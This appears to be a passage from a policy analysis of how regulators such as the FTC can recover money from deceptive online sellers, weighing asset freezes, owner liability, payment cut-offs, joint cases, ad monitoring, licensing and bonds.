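The simplest way for a firm to avoid repaying customers is to spend the money before regulators act. In August 2024, according to the FTC's complaint, one of Air AI's owners told customers seeking refunds that the owners had spent all their cash, "maxed out" their credit and given up their apartment. The company allegedly kept selling licences for up to $100,000, and one customer worried that new buyers' money would pay for his refund. When the FTC sued a year later, there may have been little left to recover.

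### Early freezes and receivers

A judge can freeze a seller's assets before the seller knows about the lawsuit. This takes an *ex parte* order, which the judge issues after hearing only one side. The FTC obtained one against Growth Cave. In the Air AI case, the FTC's *Plaintiff’s Noticed Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) requested business records and faster access to evidence but did not mention an asset freeze.

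Growth Cave's buyers will probably receive far more than Air AI's, but this does not prove that the freeze was the reason. Growth Cave's owners had valuable property for a freeze to preserve, while Air AI's owners had said a year earlier that they were broke.

A debt-relief case is stronger evidence. The *Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order with Asset Freeze* (U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, 2025) froze the assets of Accelerated Debt Settlement and put a receiver in charge. This appears to be the case in which the individual defendants agreed to hand over assets worth about $12.8 million. In April 2026 the FTC was trying to recover another $6.2 million from the companies' frozen accounts.

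A mistaken freeze could ruin an honest small firm, which may be unable to pay staff or suppliers before the court hears its side. The first order against Growth Cave lasted almost three weeks, including an extension. A court can reduce the harm by holding an early hearing, releasing money for wages, or freezing only the amount that might be refunded to buyers. These safeguards matter most when the dispute is about clinical evidence. A freeze is less likely to be a mistake if the seller cannot name the doctor in its ad.

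### Bans and owner liability

An order against a company is of little use if the owner can form another one the next day, so the FTC usually names the owners too. It has brought 175 cases about unwanted or deceptive telemarketing calls against 575 companies and 449 individuals. It has collected nearly $400 million from violators, an average of about $2.3 million per case. Complaints about unwanted calls have fallen by more than 52% since 2021. The FTC credits its enforcement, although better call-blocking by phone companies may have contributed.

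Owner liability let the FTC reach the Growth Cave house and cars. The court also banned the chief executives for life from selling business opportunities or credit repair. The order against one of them, Lucas Lee-Tyson, forbids him to own part of such a business through someone else or to help one with customer service, affiliate marketing or payments. He could still sell other products, such as joint pills, but the order forbids him to use false testimonials or misrepresent any product. If he advertised the pills with an invented patient, the FTC could go straight back to court.

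A ban works only if someone checks that owners obey it, and nobody has shown how often banned owners return under another person's name. Prison is harder to evade. Shavell points out that it can deter people who have no money to lose but is expensive for society. It is also slow to impose, taking almost six years in the 8 Figure Dream Lifestyle case.

People below the owners can also face large personal liability. Growth Cave's operations manager received the same $48.6 million judgment as the chief executives, suspended once he paid $35,000. If he had misstated his finances, he could owe the rest. An honest employee might reasonably avoid working for a young company that makes bold claims because of this risk. Requiring proof that individuals knew of the wrongdoing before they have to pay protects honest employees, but it also lets some guilty managers avoid paying.

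### Cutting off payments

Most online sellers depend on card payments, so losing a merchant account can stop them faster than a lawsuit. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko et al., 2011) found that a handful of banks handled payments for 95% of the drugs, copied luxury goods and software advertised in the spam it studied. Pressure on those banks could therefore have disrupted most of the trade. But the study is old, and sellers of real capsules can probably choose among many more payment processors.

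The best-known attempt to use this pressure in the United States went badly. In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, which investigated banks that handled payments for businesses with a high risk of fraud. Payday lenders and other lawful businesses complained that banks closed their accounts even though no court had found any wrongdoing. The department said in 2017 that it had ended the programme.

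The complaint was justified in principle. A bank earns little from one small merchant and risks a large penalty if the merchant is a fraud, so it has good reason to close the account without a hearing. Mastercard keeps a list of merchants whose accounts banks have closed for reasons such as fraud or too many chargebacks, and an entry normally lasts five years. A supplement seller with accurate ads could end up on the list after a bad month of deliveries and struggle to find another processor.

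A cut-off can also hurt the victims. The FTC alleged that Amazon had blocked, suspended or terminated about 95% of the online shops that Click Profit set up for its customers, who had each paid Click Profit at least $45,000.

Holding back part of a seller's income is a better first step. Many processors already keep a reserve, money held for a time to cover chargebacks. The Click Profit order gave the receiver any such reserves. If a processor held 10% of sales for six months, the joint-pill seller in the example would always have $180,000 in reserve, more than the $120,000 that an authority would otherwise collect. An honest company with the same margins would get its money back, but 30% of its profit would arrive six months late. Processors could limit reserves to sellers with many chargebacks and give each seller the reasons and a quick appeal. They should close an account at once only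 on strong evidence, such as a court order.

Reserves based on chargebacks would still miss a fake-doctor seller whose buyers are satisfied.

### Shared suppliers and joint cases

One of Shavell's remedies for the judgment-proof problem is to extend liability to a firm that has money and can control the wrongdoer. The FTC's settlements with two lead generators for health plans came to $145 million, thousands of times what Air AI will pay. Darby Day alleges that OpenLoop supplies dozens of telehealth storefronts. No court has ruled on that allegation, but if it is true, one order could change the practices of all of them. An order that shut OpenLoop down would hurt honest storefronts, which could suddenly lose their doctors and pharmacy because another client used fake testimonials. An order that made OpenLoop review its clients' ads would do less damage.

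Joint cases let authorities share staff and combine federal and state powers. In October 2025, the FTC and Nevada obtained a secret asset freeze and a temporary receiver in their case against American Tax Service, which allegedly impersonated the government to sell tax-debt relief (U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, *Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order with Asset Freeze*, 2025). They also won a preliminary injunction against International Markets Live, a seller of financial-trading courses, after a hearing in August 2025 (U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). These orders show that joint cases can succeed in court at an early stage, but not that they are faster than cases the FTC brings alone. For an honest firm, one joint lawsuit is probably less of a burden than two separate ones.

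### Monitoring and licensing

Most of the delay in enforcement comes before a lawsuit is filed, and automated monitoring could shorten it. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority already uses monitoring to find misleading ads, although its rulings do not prove that fewer people see such ads. Monitoring would have done little about Growth Cave, because its buyers had already gone to court. An authority that buys monitoring software without hiring investigators may find more sellers but be unable to pursue them.

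Automated ad scanning harms honest firms mainly through false alarms. The ASA scanned almost 60 million ads in 2025. If its software had wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have had about 600,000 to check. A regulator should therefore not let software order removals by itself.

Licensing works before the harm occurs. A company that needs a licence has something to lose even if it has no money, and the regulator knows where to find it. Google could check British financial advertisers, apparently with success, only because they needed a licence. American supplement sellers do not need the FDA's approval before they sell a product, so platforms and regulators have no comparable licence to check or revoke. Telehealth storefronts depend on licensed doctors and pharmacies, but the company that writes the ads may not need a medical licence itself.

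A licence could also require a firm to hold minimum assets. Shavell warns that this would shut out some people who should be in business. In his example, a chemical plant could cause millions of dollars in harm, but accidents are so rare that the expected loss is only $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who could easily cover that expected loss. Requiring a supplement company to hold enough to refund every customer would likewise exclude a careful two-person firm.

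Compulsory insurance is cheaper for such a company, but insurers generally do not cover deliberate fraud. A bond is more suitable. Another firm guarantees buyers a fixed sum and can then recover what it pays out from the seller. A $100,000 bond would cover only a small part of the $7.2 million in the joint-pill example, but before the first ad ran, the firm providing the bond would want to know who owned the company.
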